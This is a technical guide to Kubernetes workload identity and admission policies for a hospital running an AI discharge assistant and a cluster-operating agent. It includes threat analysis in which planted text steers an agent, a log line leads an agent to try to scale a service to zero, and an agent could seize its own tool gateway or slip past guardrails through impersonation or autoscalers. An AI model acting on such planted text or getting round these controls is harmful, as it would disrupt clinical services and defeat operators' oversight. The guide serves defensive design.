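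The right to create pods, which the built-in `edit` role includes, has much the same effect, because the new pod can run as the tool gateway. Someone who can open a command line in the real gateway's pod doesn't need to create one. So the identity of every workload in `discharge` is only as reliable as the people and programs with these rights, and it is worth checking who and what has them before any work on audiences.

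### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Each service account token comes from a single cluster. If the hospital also runs services on virtual machines outside Kubernetes or in a second cluster, it needs names valid across all of them. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for such names. The agent's name could be `spiffe://hospital.example/ns/discharge/sa/agent`, where `hospital.example` is the trust domain, the set of systems that share one root of trust. SPIRE is the most common software for issuing SPIFFE identities.

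Any system that hands out credentials faces a circular problem, because a program seems to need a credential to prove that it deserves one. SPIRE avoids this by gathering evidence about the program from its surroundings. It has a central server and a program on every node. (SPIRE's documentation calls the latter an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI.)

1. The node program proves to the SPIRE server which machine it runs on. On a cloud machine it can present an identity document signed by the cloud provider. On Kubernetes it can present its own service account token, which the server checks through TokenReview.
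2. An administrator registers each workload with the properties it must have, such as a namespace, a service account or a particular container image.
3. A workload that wants its identity connects to the node program through a local socket and presents no credential.
4. The node program asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling, and asks the kubelet which pod the process belongs to. If the properties match a registration, it hands over the credential and later renews it.

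The credential comes in two forms:

| | Certificate (X509-SVID) | Token (JWT-SVID) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the SPIFFE ID appears | In the certificate's alternative name field | In the `sub` claim |
| Proof of identity | The caller proves that it holds the matching private key | The caller presents the token |
| If someone copies it in transit | Useless without the private key | Usable until it expires |
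| Suits | Direct connections with mutual TLS | Calls through a proxy that ends the encrypted connection |

The certificate form is the better choice for the hospital's six permitted pairs because the model server could not replay the agent's certificate without the private key, which never leaves the agent's pod. Where a token is unavoidable, a SPIFFE token can have a shorter lifetime than the minimum Kubernetes allows for its own tokens. The sample SPIFFE token in *Workload Identity Practices* lasts five minutes.

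SPIRE still gets most of its evidence from Kubernetes. Someone who can create a pod with the gateway's service account can usually also copy the gateway's labels, and SPIRE will then issue the gateway's identity to that pod. A registration that also requires a specific image makes this harder, because the intruder has to run the hospital's own gateway program, though perhaps with different settings.

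There is less need for SPIRE within a single cluster now that Kubernetes can deliver certificates to pods itself. This previously required outside software such as cert-manager or SPIRE, according to Kubernetes (2025), which introduced pod certificates as a beta feature in version 1.35. Kubernetes (2026) declared the feature stable in version 1.37, released in August. An engineer requests a certificate in the pod's specification, much like a projected token, and the kubelet puts the key and certificate in the pod. The administrator still has to deploy a signer, the program that decides who gets a certificate and issues it. A hospital with one cluster could start with pod certificates. SPIRE is worth its extra servers once workloads outside the cluster need names under the same scheme, or once the service account alone is too coarse to identify a workload.

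### Exchange a token for a cloud role

Suppose the hospital moves its patient records database to a cloud provider. The records server then needs a credential that the provider accepts. An engineer could store a password in the cluster, but someone would have to replace it regularly and a thief could use it from anywhere. With federation, the provider agrees to trust tokens signed by the cluster:

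1. The kubelet gives the records server an extra token whose audience is the provider's token service.
2. The records server sends this token to the token service.
3. The token service checks the signature against the cluster's public keys and looks for a binding, a stored rule that links this issuer and subject to a role.
4. It returns a temporary cloud credential, which the records server uses to open the database.

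| Provider | How the workload exchanges its token | Where the binding is |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A call to the Security Token Service, `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` | The trust policy of the AWS role |
| Azure | An OAuth request to Microsoft Entra ID, with the token as the client's proof of identity | A federated credential on the Azure identity, listing issuer, subject and audience |
| Google Cloud | OAuth token exchange at the Security Token Service | An identity pool that trusts the cluster, and access rules that name the service account |

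Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho favour the form Azure uses. They advise against token exchange and provider-specific calls for this purpose because both hinder interoperability. That concerns people who write libraries, but the wording of the binding matters much more for security.

A binding that is too broad removes the separation between workloads. If an AWS trust policy checks the issuer and audience but not the subject, every service account in the cluster can assume the role, including the code sandbox's. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, clusters in the same project share an identity pool, so an account named `records-server` in the `discharge` namespace of a test cluster has the same cloud access as the matching account in the cluster that serves real patients. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn more generally that an attribute such as the issuer may not identify a single trusted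 party when several tenants share a platform.

The team responsible for the patient database should own the binding, because it can judge who needs the data. The application team should be able to propose changes but not approve them. If one team could both edit the binding and create pods in `discharge`, it could give itself any access the cloud role allows. Even with a well-written binding, the cluster's administrators can obtain a token for any account, so the database team has to accept that it is trusting them with the database before it agrees to the federation.

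The provider generally checks the token's signature without asking the hospital's API server, so it can accept a token from a pod that no longer exists. Deleting the pod also does not cancel the cloud credential, which has its own expiry time. This limits how quickly the hospital can cut off a workload's access.

### How finely to identify an agent

These methods identify a workload or a pod. An AI agent may work on many tasks at once in one pod, and engineers disagree about whether each task needs its own identity. If the hospital's two agent pods each handle 20 drafts at a time, all 40 sessions call the tool gateway as `system:serviceaccount:discharge:agent`.

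| Level | Number in the example | Where the gateway finds it | What a rule can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1 | The `sub` claim | Allow the agent to call the gateway |
| Pod | 2 | The `pod` claim | Cut off one compromised replica |
| Session | 40 | Nowhere in the token | Limit a call to one patient |

One view is that a service account per workload is enough. The 40 sessions run the same image and use the same tools, so the same row of the permission table applies to all of them. The pod claim and `jti` already let an investigator tell the replicas apart. More identities would mean more bindings and registrations that people could get wrong.

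The other side replies that the sessions are alike only in their code. One session may read Mr A's record and another Mrs B's, and a rule based only on the shared name has to allow both. Using the pod claim to tell them apart is awkward. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho advise platforms to make workloads distinguishable by the subject alone, so that rule writers need not know each platform's special claims. They also advise that a token should not outlive its workload. Kubernetes cannot ensure this through expiry for a two-minute session, because its shortest token lasts ten minutes.

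The joint guide from the six national agencies recommends a distinct identity for each agent, but two replicas could count as one agent or two, so the recommendation does not settle whether replicas can share an identity.

Which side is right depends on how far an attacker gets into the system. The hospital could keep the shared service account and give each session a second credential that identifies the patient. Or it could start a new pod for every draft, so that the pod's `uid` identifies the session. SPIRE can give each of these pods its own name.

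| Attack | Session credentials in a shared pod | One pod per session |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text steers the model, but the agent's own code works as written | The agent attaches the credential for the right patient, so the gateway refuses other records | The gateway refuses other records |
| The attacker runs code inside the agent's process | The attacker can use the credentials of all 20 sessions | The attacker has the credentials of one session |

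So a more specific name protects against planted text even when sessions share a process, but it doesn't contain an attacker who controls the process. Podala Narasimha's threat model assumes that the agent process can't be trusted, and under that assumption only the separate pod is adequate. Using a separate pod adds start-up time to every draft. It also requires a program that is allowed to create pods in `discharge`, and such a program can obtain the identity of any workload there.

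For the hospital, session credentials seem the better first step. Model-written code runs in the separate sandbox, so planted text is a more likely attack than a takeover of the agent's process. The service account then identifies the workload making the call, and the session credential, which should derive from the doctor's own login, identifies the doctor it is acting for. An agent that runs arbitrary code in its own pod would need the stricter arrangement from the start.

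Standards for workload identity are still in draft. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) had these among its documents in the spring of 2026:

| Draft | Version | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Practices | 04, 10 April 2026 | How existing platforms issue and exchange credentials |
| WIMSE Architecture | 07, 2 March 2026 | A common design for identity across platforms |
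| Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures | 03, 7 April 2026 | Requests that the calling workload signs with its own key |

An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it. The practices draft expires on 12 October 2026, and the March version of the architecture draft has already expired, so implementers should look for newer versions. The practices draft covers workloads in general and has no section on AI agents. The draft on signatures is the most relevant to the hospital's remaining weakness, because a service that requires signed requests can reject a caller who has only copied a token.

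## Write admission rules for what may be deployed and changed

Token checks cannot stop someone who creates a pod under the tool gateway's service account, but admission rules can. Kubernetes includes two tools for this: Pod Security Admission, which enforces a fixed list of requirements, and admission policies, which administrators write themselves. Policy engines such as Kyverno and Gatekeeper can also use outside data, but they run as webhooks, so the hospital would have to maintain another service.

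The feature statuses below are those of version 1.37, the newest release. Kubernetes has scheduled version 1.38 for 16 December 2026.

### Pod Security Admission

Pod Security Admission limits how much access a pod has to the machine it runs on. It offers three levels:

| Level | What a pod may do |
|---|---|
| Privileged | Anything |
| Baseline | Run normally, but without privileged containers, the node's own network or process list, or mounts of the node's directories |
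| Restricted | As baseline, but its containers must also run as a non-root user, give up special Linux capabilities and use a system-call filter |

Alauda's *Pod Security Admission*, documentation from a vendor of Kubernetes platforms, lists the extra requirements of the restricted level. An administrator chooses a level by labelling the namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
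  name: discharge
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version: v1.37
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
```

The `enforce` label rejects pods that violate the level, while the `warn` label only sends a warning to whoever made the request. An `audit` label writes violations to the audit log. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, enforcement applies to pods but not to the Deployments that create them. If an engineer submits a Deployment with a privileged container, the API server accepts it but then rejects each pod that the controller tries to create, so none of the pods run. Warnings do apply to Deployments, so the `warn` label alerts the engineer when they submit the Deployment. The version label keeps a Kubernetes upgrade from changing the requirements.

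A level covers the whole namespace, so programs that need the node's files, such as SPIRE's node program, belong in a different namespace from the assistant. An administrator can also exempt usernames, but should not exempt the controllers that create pods, because that would exempt everyone who can create a Deployment. Administrators should be just as careful about granting the right to edit Namespace objects, because anyone who has it can change the label to `privileged`.

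These levels, including restricted, don't limit which image a pod runs or which service account it uses.

### Admission policies in CEL

For rules of its own, the hospital can use ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* proposed it as an alternative to validating webhooks that runs inside the API server, and it has been stable since version 1.30. An administrator writes up to three objects, as Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes:

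- The policy contains the logic.
- The binding states where the policy applies and whether a violation leads to a denial, a warning or an entry in the audit log. A policy without a binding has no effect.
- An optional parameter object supplies values, such as a list of approved images, that administrators can change without editing the logic.

The logic consists of expressions in CEL, the Common Expression Language, which must all evaluate to true. For example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5` limits a Deployment to five pods. An expression can read the submitted object (`object`), the stored version (`oldObject`), the sender and action (`request`), and the namespace. When someone deletes an object, `object` is null, so deletion rules must use the other variables.

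CEL can also test the sender's permissions through a variable named `authorizer`. This could stop holders of the `edit` role from using another workload's service account. The hospital could define a custom RBAC verb, `use`, and refuse any Deployment whose sender lacks that verb on the service account it specifies. The rule has to cover Deployments and every other kind of object that produces pods, because a check on the pods themselves would test the permissions of the controller that creates them instead of the user's.

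CEL rules most easily go wrong when a field is missing. If a rule requires `object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'` and a pod has no such field, the expression produces an error instead of false. The API server rejects the request by default, but admits it if the policy's `failurePolicy` is set to `Ignore`. The rule would then reject pods with the wrong runtime but admit pods with no isolated runtime. Testing for the field with `has()` avoids this.

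When an administrator saves a policy, the API server rejects it if it has syntax errors. If the policy only has a misspelt field, the server adds a warning to the policy's status, but the policy still takes effect. Policies that use a wildcard to match all kinds of object aren't checked for misspelt fields.

MutatingAdmissionPolicy, the counterpart that changes objects, either merges in new fields or applies a patch, according to Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy*. It reached beta in version 1.34 and became stable in April with version 1.36, as Kubernetes (2026) announced. Older examples, including the one from iximiuz Labs, use the API version `v1beta1`, but new policies should use `v1`. The hospital could use a mutating policy to switch off the default token in every pod. The hospital should still have a validating rule for anything it relies on, because another mutating step may change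 the object again before validation.

### When a policy engine is worth running

An admission policy cannot contact another system, so the hospital needs a webhook for any decision that depends on something outside the request and the parameter object, such as a signature in an image registry. Few organisations write their own, because Kyverno and Gatekeeper already provide one that evaluates written rules.

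| | Pod Security Admission | Admission policies | Kyverno | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | None; three fixed levels | CEL | YAML with CEL | Mainly Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent |
| Outside data | No | No, only objects in the cluster | Yes | Yes, through add-on providers |
| Can alter objects | No | Yes, with a mutating policy | Yes, and it can create and delete related objects | Yes |
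| Speed | Runs in the API server | Runs in the API server | Adds a network call | Adds a network call |
| If a check cannot finish | Some errors lead to the strictest level | Rejects the request unless set to `Ignore` | Depends on the webhook's setting | Depends on the webhook's setting |
| Status | Stable since 1.25 | Validating stable since 1.30, mutating since 1.36 | Separate project | Separate project |

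According to iximiuz Labs, a webhook adds delay, needs certificates, is hard to debug, and can block work across the cluster if it fails. They give no timings for the delay. For most hospitals, an outage matters more than the delay, because deployments are rare and a few milliseconds make no difference to them.

A post on Kyverno from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, shows what an engine adds, although it is plainly advocacy. Kyverno can create a network policy that blocks all traffic whenever someone adds a namespace, and it can scan for existing objects that break a new rule. These are better reasons to install it than the post's example of preventing people from deleting two critical databases. An admission policy could do that too, because the rule needs only the request and the stored object.

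The choice between the engines depends largely on what an organisation already uses. A team that writes Rego for its tool gateway can use the same language in Gatekeeper. Podala Narasimha notes that the built-in policy product on Azure's managed Kubernetes service is based on Gatekeeper. Kyverno may suit a team that starts from nothing, because its rules look more like the Kubernetes files the team writes anyway.

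The hospital can enforce most of its admission rules without either. It should use Pod Security Admission to restrict access to the node, admission policies for rules that can be checked from the request alone, and Kyverno to verify signatures.

### The hospital's deployment rules

The hospital adopts these rules for `discharge`:

| Rule | Enforced with |
|---|---|
| No pod is privileged or mounts directories from the node | Pod Security Admission, restricted level |
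| Every pod runs under a named service account, never `default` | Admission policy |
| A pod's `app` label is the name of its service account | Admission policy |
| Each service account runs only the image built for it | Admission policy |
| The code sandbox has no token | Admission policy |
| The code sandbox uses an isolated runtime, which puts an extra barrier between its code and the node's kernel | Admission policy |
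| Every image and every model file has a valid signature from the hospital's build system | Kyverno |

All of these rules apply to pods, because Kubernetes runs every program in a pod. A rule that covered only Deployments would miss Jobs and pods created directly.

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false keeps the default token out of the code sandbox, but an engineer could still add a projected token or an old token Secret as a volume. A safer admission rule allows the sandbox to mount only an empty scratch directory and the file with the cluster's public keys. If an engineer forgets to switch off the default token, Kubernetes adds a volume for it before the validating rules run, so the API server rejects the pod. The rule should also forbid environment variables filled from Secrets, since one of them could contain a permanent token.

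A pod can run an unapproved program from an approved image, because the `command` field in the pod's specification replaces the program that the image normally starts. If the gateway's image includes a shell, an intruder can put a script in the specification and run it under the gateway's account, even though the image is properly signed. The hospital can forbid `command` and `args` for its seven workloads, which don't need either field.

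Engineers can also add a debugging container to a running pod. They do this through a separate subresource, `pods/ephemeralcontainers`, which a rule on `pods` does not match. The image rules have to list both and check init containers as well as the main ones.

### Reserve the labels that network rules use

Network policies usually select pods by label. The hospital's policy for the records server will allow connections from pods labelled `app: tool-gateway`. Anyone with permission to update pods can change their labels while they run. One command could relabel the code sandbox as `tool-gateway` and let it connect to the records server. Pod Security Admission would not block this, because it does not check label changes.

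Kubernetes also uses labels to decide which pods receive the calls to a service, so an impostor pod labelled `records-server` would receive some of the gateway's calls. Each call carries a genuine token for the records server, which the impostor could present to the real server.

The hospital can prevent both by tying the label to something that nobody can change after the pod starts. The service account is such a field:

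```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: label-matches-account
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "CREATE"]
      apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.serviceAccountName != 'default' &&
      has(object.metadata.labels) &&
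      'app' in object.metadata.labels &&
      object.metadata.labels['app'] == object.spec.serviceAccountName
    message: "the app label must name the pod's own service account"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: label-matches-account
spec:
  policyName: label-matches-account
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
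      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: discharge
```

The attempt to relabel the code sandbox now fails, because its service account is still `code-sandbox`. Someone who wants the gateway's connections has to create a pod under the gateway's account, and the rules on `use` permissions and images apply to that pod. The policy protects only the `app` label, so the hospital must extend it if its network policies start to select pods by another label. The hospital should also let only the nodes write to `pods/status`, since a write there can also change a pod's labels.

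The binding selects the namespace by a label that Kubernetes sets to the namespace's name. Network policies that admit traffic from other namespaces should use the same label. If they used a label such as `team: clinical`, anyone who could edit a namespace could add that label and admit traffic from all of its pods.

Developers can often exempt their own work from a rule. An image rule in Kubernetes' documentation skips any Deployment that has the label `exempt: "true"`, which an engineer can add to their own Deployment. CNCF's rule on databases permits a deletion if the database has a certain annotation, which anyone who can edit the database can add. The examples from iximiuz Labs apply only to objects labelled for the exercise, which is convenient in a tutorial, but in a working cluster a developer could avoid the rule by leaving the label off. A sound exception depends on who sends the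 request, or on a parameter object that the sender cannot edit.

### Check signatures on images and models

The rule that the image's name must begin with `registry.hospital.example/` stops someone from running a program from the public internet. It doesn't help if an attacker can upload to the hospital's registry. A signature shows that the build system produced the image:

1. The build system uploads the new image, and the registry identifies it by its digest, a hash of its contents.
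2. The build system signs the digest with its private key, for instance with the open-source tool cosign, and stores the signature in the registry.
3. An engineer deploys the image. The API server sends the pod's specification to Kyverno.
4. Kyverno fetches the signature from the registry and checks it against the build system's public key.
5. If the check succeeds, Kyverno replaces the image's tag with the digest.

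The last step matters because a tag such as `agent:4.3` can point to one image during the check and a different one when the node downloads it, while a digest always refers to the same contents.

The Kubernetes documentation gives this kind of check as an example of how webhooks can use outside data. Podala Narasimha lists the cloud providers' equivalents: signatures from AWS Signer or Notation on Amazon's service, Notation with the Ratify verifier on Azure, and Binary Authorization on Google Cloud.

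The hospital has only seven images, so it could use a simpler check that needs no webhook. Its build system would verify each image's signature and write the approved digests for each workload into a parameter object, and an admission policy would compare each pod's image with that list. The list would be as sensitive as the signing key, because anyone who can edit it can approve an image. The policy's binding should deny requests when the list is missing.

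A signature proves where an image came from but not that it is safe. If someone finds a flaw in version 4.2, its signature stays valid, so an attacker could redeploy the old version. A list of current digests handles this better because the hospital can remove the flawed version's entry.

#### Model files

The model server's image usually contains the software that runs the model but not the model itself, which may be many gigabytes in separate files. The server often loads these files from a storage bucket when it starts. An attacker who can write to that bucket can replace the model, and every image check will still pass. The new model might, for example, leave allergies out of summaries. Model files in some formats can also run code when a program opens them.

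Since version 1.36 Kubernetes has had stable support for mounting the contents of a registry as a volume, which gives models the same digests and versions as images:

```yaml
volumes:
- name: model
  image:
    reference: registry.hospital.example/models/summary@sha256:<digest>
```

The model's digest now appears in the pod's specification, where an admission rule can check it. But a signature rule written for containers might not cover this field, so the hospital has to add the field to the rule and test the rule with an unsigned model. It should also test the volume against the restricted security level, which accepts only certain types.

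If a model is too large for the registry, the hospital can require a start-up container that verifies the files before the server opens them. The admission rule checks that this container is present and runs the approved image. The files must be read-only after verification so that no one can replace them before the server loads them. Neither method covers new models that a server accepts through its own interface while it runs, so the hospital should switch that interface off.

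### Rules for an agent that operates a cluster

The discharge assistant never changes the cluster. But suppose the hospital's IT department also runs an agent that reads alerts and repairs services, for example by adding pods when the front end is slow. Podala Narasimha's design includes a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy as a guardrail for such agents. The policy applies to requests from service accounts in a namespace named `agents` that create, update or delete Deployments or StatefulSets, or that change their number of pods. It has three rules:

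- The agent may not touch the `agents` namespace or any namespace whose name begins with `kube-`, where the control plane's own programs run.
- The agent may not delete a workload.
- If the request contains a number of pods, the number must be above zero.

Assume that RBAC permits the agent to send each of the following requests with its own token:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Scale the front end from two pods to three | Admitted: it breaks none of the rules |
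| Scale the front end to zero | Denied if the agent edits the Deployment itself; uncertain if it uses the separate scaling address |
| Delete the front end's Deployment | Denied by the rule on deletion |
| Edit a Deployment in `kube-system` | Denied by the rule on namespaces |

The third rule may not block the usual command, `kubectl scale`, when it sets the number of pods to zero. The command sends its request to `deployments/scale`, where the submitted object is a record named Scale. The number of pods is an optional field in that record, and Kubernetes normally omits an optional number when it is zero. If the API server omits it before evaluating the CEL expression, the request contains no number and the rule admits it. Podala Narasimha reports no test of the policy, so an administrator should try this request on a test cluster, or write the rule so that a missing number counts as zero.

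His policy for the tool gateway also forbids scaling to zero, so the gateway might block the agent first. But he presents the admission policy as the control that still works when the gateway is misconfigured, so it must be correct by itself.

#### Requests under another name

The guardrail depends entirely on the sender's username. If the username doesn't match, the API server skips the policy.

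| Who sends the change | Username that the API server evaluates | Does the guardrail apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, with its own token | `system:serviceaccount:agents:operator` | Yes |
| A tool server in the namespace `agent-tools` | `system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:kubernetes` | No |
| The agent or a tool server, impersonating an engineer | `j.kaya@hospital.example` | No |
| A controller, acting on an object the agent created | The controller's service account | No |

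The second row describes the normal case in Podala Narasimha's design. His agent has no network route to the API server, and tool servers in a separate namespace hold the credentials, so the printed policy applies only if someone obtains the agent's token and uses it from elsewhere. In one of his attack walkthroughs, a planted log line leads the agent to try to scale a payment service to zero, and the admission policy blocks the request after the gateway fails to stop it. The policy as printed would not block that request, because it comes from the tool server. His list of components does call for policies that match tool servers as well as agents, so the error is in the example, not the design. But someone who copied the example would have no protection on the route the agent uses.

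Impersonation lets an authorised program send a request as another user. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that the API server authenticates the real sender, then replaces the sender's details with those of the impersonated user and evaluates the request. Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation so that an agent acting for an engineer has only the engineer's permissions. This is a good reason to use it, but it also removes the guardrail, because the request now looks as if the engineer had sent it, and the engineer may well have permission to delete a Deployment.

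Constrained impersonation, a beta feature in development since before Kubernetes 1.36, reduces the danger. An impersonator needs one permission to act as a given user and another for each action it takes as that user. In an example from Kubernetes' *KEP-5284*, a service account may act as one user only to list and watch pods in one namespace. Older impersonation rules keep working, so an administrator has to remove them for the new limits to be effective. Because these permissions are RBAC rules, they still cannot distinguish scaling to zero from other scaling.

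For changes, the hospital should therefore avoid impersonation. The tool gateway can check whether the engineer may make the change, and the tool server can then make it under its own service account, which the guardrail can match.

#### Objects outside the policy

The guardrail covers two kinds of object. If RBAC gives the agent access to others, it can cause much the same harm through them:

| Object | What the agent could do |
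|---|---|
| DaemonSet | Delete a program that runs on every node, such as a log collector |
| Job or pod | Start a program of its own |
| ConfigMap | Break the cluster's DNS by editing its settings in `kube-system` |
| Service | Send the front end's calls to different pods |
| Network policy | Remove a restriction on traffic |
| Namespace | Delete everything in it, including the Deployments the guardrail protects |
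| HorizontalPodAutoscaler | Have a controller reduce a workload to zero pods |

The last of these became easier in August. A HorizontalPodAutoscaler is an object that defines how a controller adjusts the number of pods to the load. Kubernetes 1.37 enabled by default the option to scale down to zero pods when a workload is idle. This option works only with measures other than processor or memory load, such as the length of a queue. An agent could shut a service down by choosing a measure that always reads zero, and the request to scale down would come from the controller rather than the agent.

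The namespace rule also misses the tool gateway, which Podala Narasimha's network rules place in `agentgateway-system`, a namespace without the `kube-` prefix. The agent could edit the gateway's Deployment, swap its image and so take control of the component that checks the agent's calls.

Podala Narasimha expects RBAC to prevent much of this. He gives agents read-only roles by default and denies them access to Secrets and RBAC objects and the right to open a command line in a pod. The guardrail is then a second check on the few changes that RBAC permits, which works as long as the roles stay narrow. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a wildcard permission also covers object types added to the cluster later, and no list of forbidden actions can cover those in advance.

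A safer policy lists what the agent may do and refuses the rest. For an agent whose only task is to adjust the number of pods, it could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: operator-agent-allowlist
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["*"]
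      resources: ["*/*"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: agents-and-their-tool-servers
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE' &&
      request.resource.group == 'apps' &&
      request.resource.resource == 'deployments' &&
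      request.subResource == 'scale' &&
      request.namespace in ['discharge', 'billing'] &&
      has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0
    message: "agents may only scale Deployments in approved namespaces"
```

This policy needs a binding with the action `Deny`, like the policy on labels. It covers the tool servers and rejects scaling to zero whether or not the number is present. RBAC still controls reads. The policy cannot protect every kind of object, because Kubernetes exempts some, including the bindings that put admission policies into force. The agent's roles must exclude access to the exempt objects. Loading the most important rules from files on the control plane's disk adds another layer of defence.

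Even this policy would let the agent cut a service from 50 pods to one. Another expression could compare `object` with `oldObject` and reject any request to remove more than half of the pods at once. The agent could still get down to one pod in six requests. An admission policy evaluates each request separately and doesn't count earlier ones, so a limit on repeated changes has to come from the tool gateway.

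## Keep admission rules working and in place

The hospital's signature rule depends on Kyverno, a separate program that can crash. The hospital's other rules run inside the API server, but an administrator can delete most of them with one command.

### When the policy engine does not answer

When someone creates a pod in `discharge`, the API server sends the specification to Kyverno and waits for an answer. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, an administrator can set a time limit of 1 to 30 seconds for each webhook, and the default is 10. If the engine returns an error or misses the limit, the API server follows the webhook's `failurePolicy`:

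| Setting | What the API server does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `Fail` (the default) | Refuses the request | Nobody can deploy, and Kubernetes can't replace pods that fail |
| `Ignore` | Admits the request unchecked | A forbidden pod can start, and it keeps running after the engine recovers |

Existing pods keep running under either setting, so a short Kyverno outage would not interrupt the doctors. But if a node failed during the outage, `Fail` would prevent its pods from starting on another node.

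With `Ignore`, an attacker may be able to crash or overload the engine and then submit a forbidden pod. An early version of Gatekeeper used `Ignore` by default because the engine ran as a single copy, and its developers relied on a later audit to find any forbidden pods that had been admitted. An audit can find an unsigned program only after the program has started, and by then it may have copied patient data.

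SysEleven, a cloud provider, points out that a long time limit can also stop `Ignore` from working. Many client programs give up after 30 seconds, so if the webhook has the same limit, the client cancels the request before the API server can admit it. The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another, so their delays add up, and three unresponsive ones at the default 10 seconds each would have the same effect.

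The metric `apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count` has a label that distinguishes requests rejected for breaking a rule from requests rejected because the policy engine failed. If the failure policy is `Ignore`, the hospital should watch `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count` instead.

### Deadlocks and exemptions

An engine outage can spread to the whole cluster. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* describes the usual chain of events:

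1. The engine becomes unreachable, for instance because its node restarts.
2. The webhook is set to `Fail`, so the API server refuses every change the webhook covers.
3. The webhook covers almost everything, including the namespaces that engineers need for the repair.
4. The repair requires changes, which the API server refuses.

If Kyverno's webhook covered Kyverno's own namespace, the API server would have to call Kyverno before creating a Kyverno pod. If no Kyverno pods were running, none could start. An engine that is running can also block itself. In an example from Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, an engine rejects pods without a certain label, and its own Deployment lacks that label. When the engine's node fails, the engine rejects the pod that would replace it.

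Venafi describes an outage on Google's managed Kubernetes service. A webhook for Open Policy Agent made the API server intermittently unavailable, so nodes could not report their health. Google's automatic repair then treated the nodes as broken and recreated them. The engineers restored the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration. Afterwards they limited the webhook to two kinds of object in the namespaces that development teams use.

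Deleting the configuration works because Kubernetes does not apply webhooks to their own configurations. Gatekeeper's *Emergency Recovery* gives the command and notes that it removes all the engine's admission checks until someone restores the configuration. Changing the setting to `Ignore` is easier to reverse. In some installations, another program recreates a deleted configuration, and Gatekeeper's documentation advises planning for this. Once the engine is running again, someone has to look for forbidden objects that were admitted in the meantime and fix them by hand, as Styra advises.

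The hospital can avoid most of this by limiting Kyverno's webhook to pods in `discharge`. An outage then can't block Kyverno itself, the network plugin or the programs in `kube-system`. It also can't block the TokenReviews that the records server uses to check tokens. A webhook that matched everything could have blocked them, though since version 1.37 the API server by default no longer sends them to webhooks.

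Every exempt namespace is a gap in enforcement. Anyone who can create pods in Kyverno's namespace can run an unsigned program there under Kyverno's service account, so very few people should have that permission. The built-in rules can still cover the namespace because they don't need Kyverno to be running. Administrators may also have exemptions they didn't write. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Gatekeeper operator overview* describes an installer that exempts system namespaces by default. Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* explains how to exempt a namespace from the webhook but not from the audit, so violations there still appear in reports.

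An organisation can also exempt people for emergencies. Kubernetes' documentation shows a condition that skips a webhook for anyone who has the custom RBAC verb `breakglass` on that webhook. The hospital could grant this verb to two named administrators and raise an alert whenever one of them uses it. It should first check who has wildcard permissions, because a role that allows every verb on every object, such as `cluster-admin`, already includes `breakglass`.

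### A setting for each hospital rule

| Rule | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No privileged pods or mounts of node directories | Nothing to set | Pod Security Admission is part of the API server |
| Named service account and matching `app` label | `Fail` | No outside engine can go down, so an error most likely means an unusual pod or a faulty rule |
| Each service account runs only its own image | `Fail`, and deny if the list of images is missing | Any image could otherwise run under the gateway's account |
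| No token and an isolated runtime for the code sandbox | `Fail` | Model-written code could otherwise get a token or direct access to the node's kernel |
| Valid signatures, checked by Kyverno | `Fail`, with a 5-second limit, for pods in `discharge` only | An unsigned program could read patient records, while doctors can write summaries by hand during an outage |
| Mutating policy that switches off the default token | `Ignore` | A validating rule rejects pods that still have the token |

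The last row follows the Kubernetes project's advice to let mutating steps fail open and check the result afterwards. This is safe only if a validating rule rejects the default token on every workload that doesn't use it, and so far the hospital has such a rule only for the code sandbox. The Kyverno rule that replaces image tags with digests should stay on `Fail`, because the signature check depends on it.

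Five seconds is only a starting point. Kyverno has to contact the registry, so the engineers should measure how long a normal check takes and set the limit comfortably above that.

These settings suit an assistant that the hospital can do without for a few hours. For software that clinicians need at all times, the hospital should run several copies of Kyverno on different nodes, or replace the signature check with the list of approved digests.

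### From recording to warning to refusing

A new rule can block legitimate work even if the engine runs perfectly. Square's *Kube-Policies* describes how the payments company introduces rules on clusters that many teams share. Its engine, built on Open Policy Agent, had run in production for about a year at the time of writing. Each validating rule goes through three stages:

1. In the monitoring stage, the engine only records violations in the audit log.
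2. In the warning stage, it also sends the user a warning but still admits the request.
3. In the deny stage, it refuses the request.

Square moves a rule to the next stage in development clusters first, then in staging and finally in production. Rules that alter objects have only two stages, because their purpose is to fix a specification without involving the user. In the first stage, the engine records the change it would have made, and in the second it makes the change.

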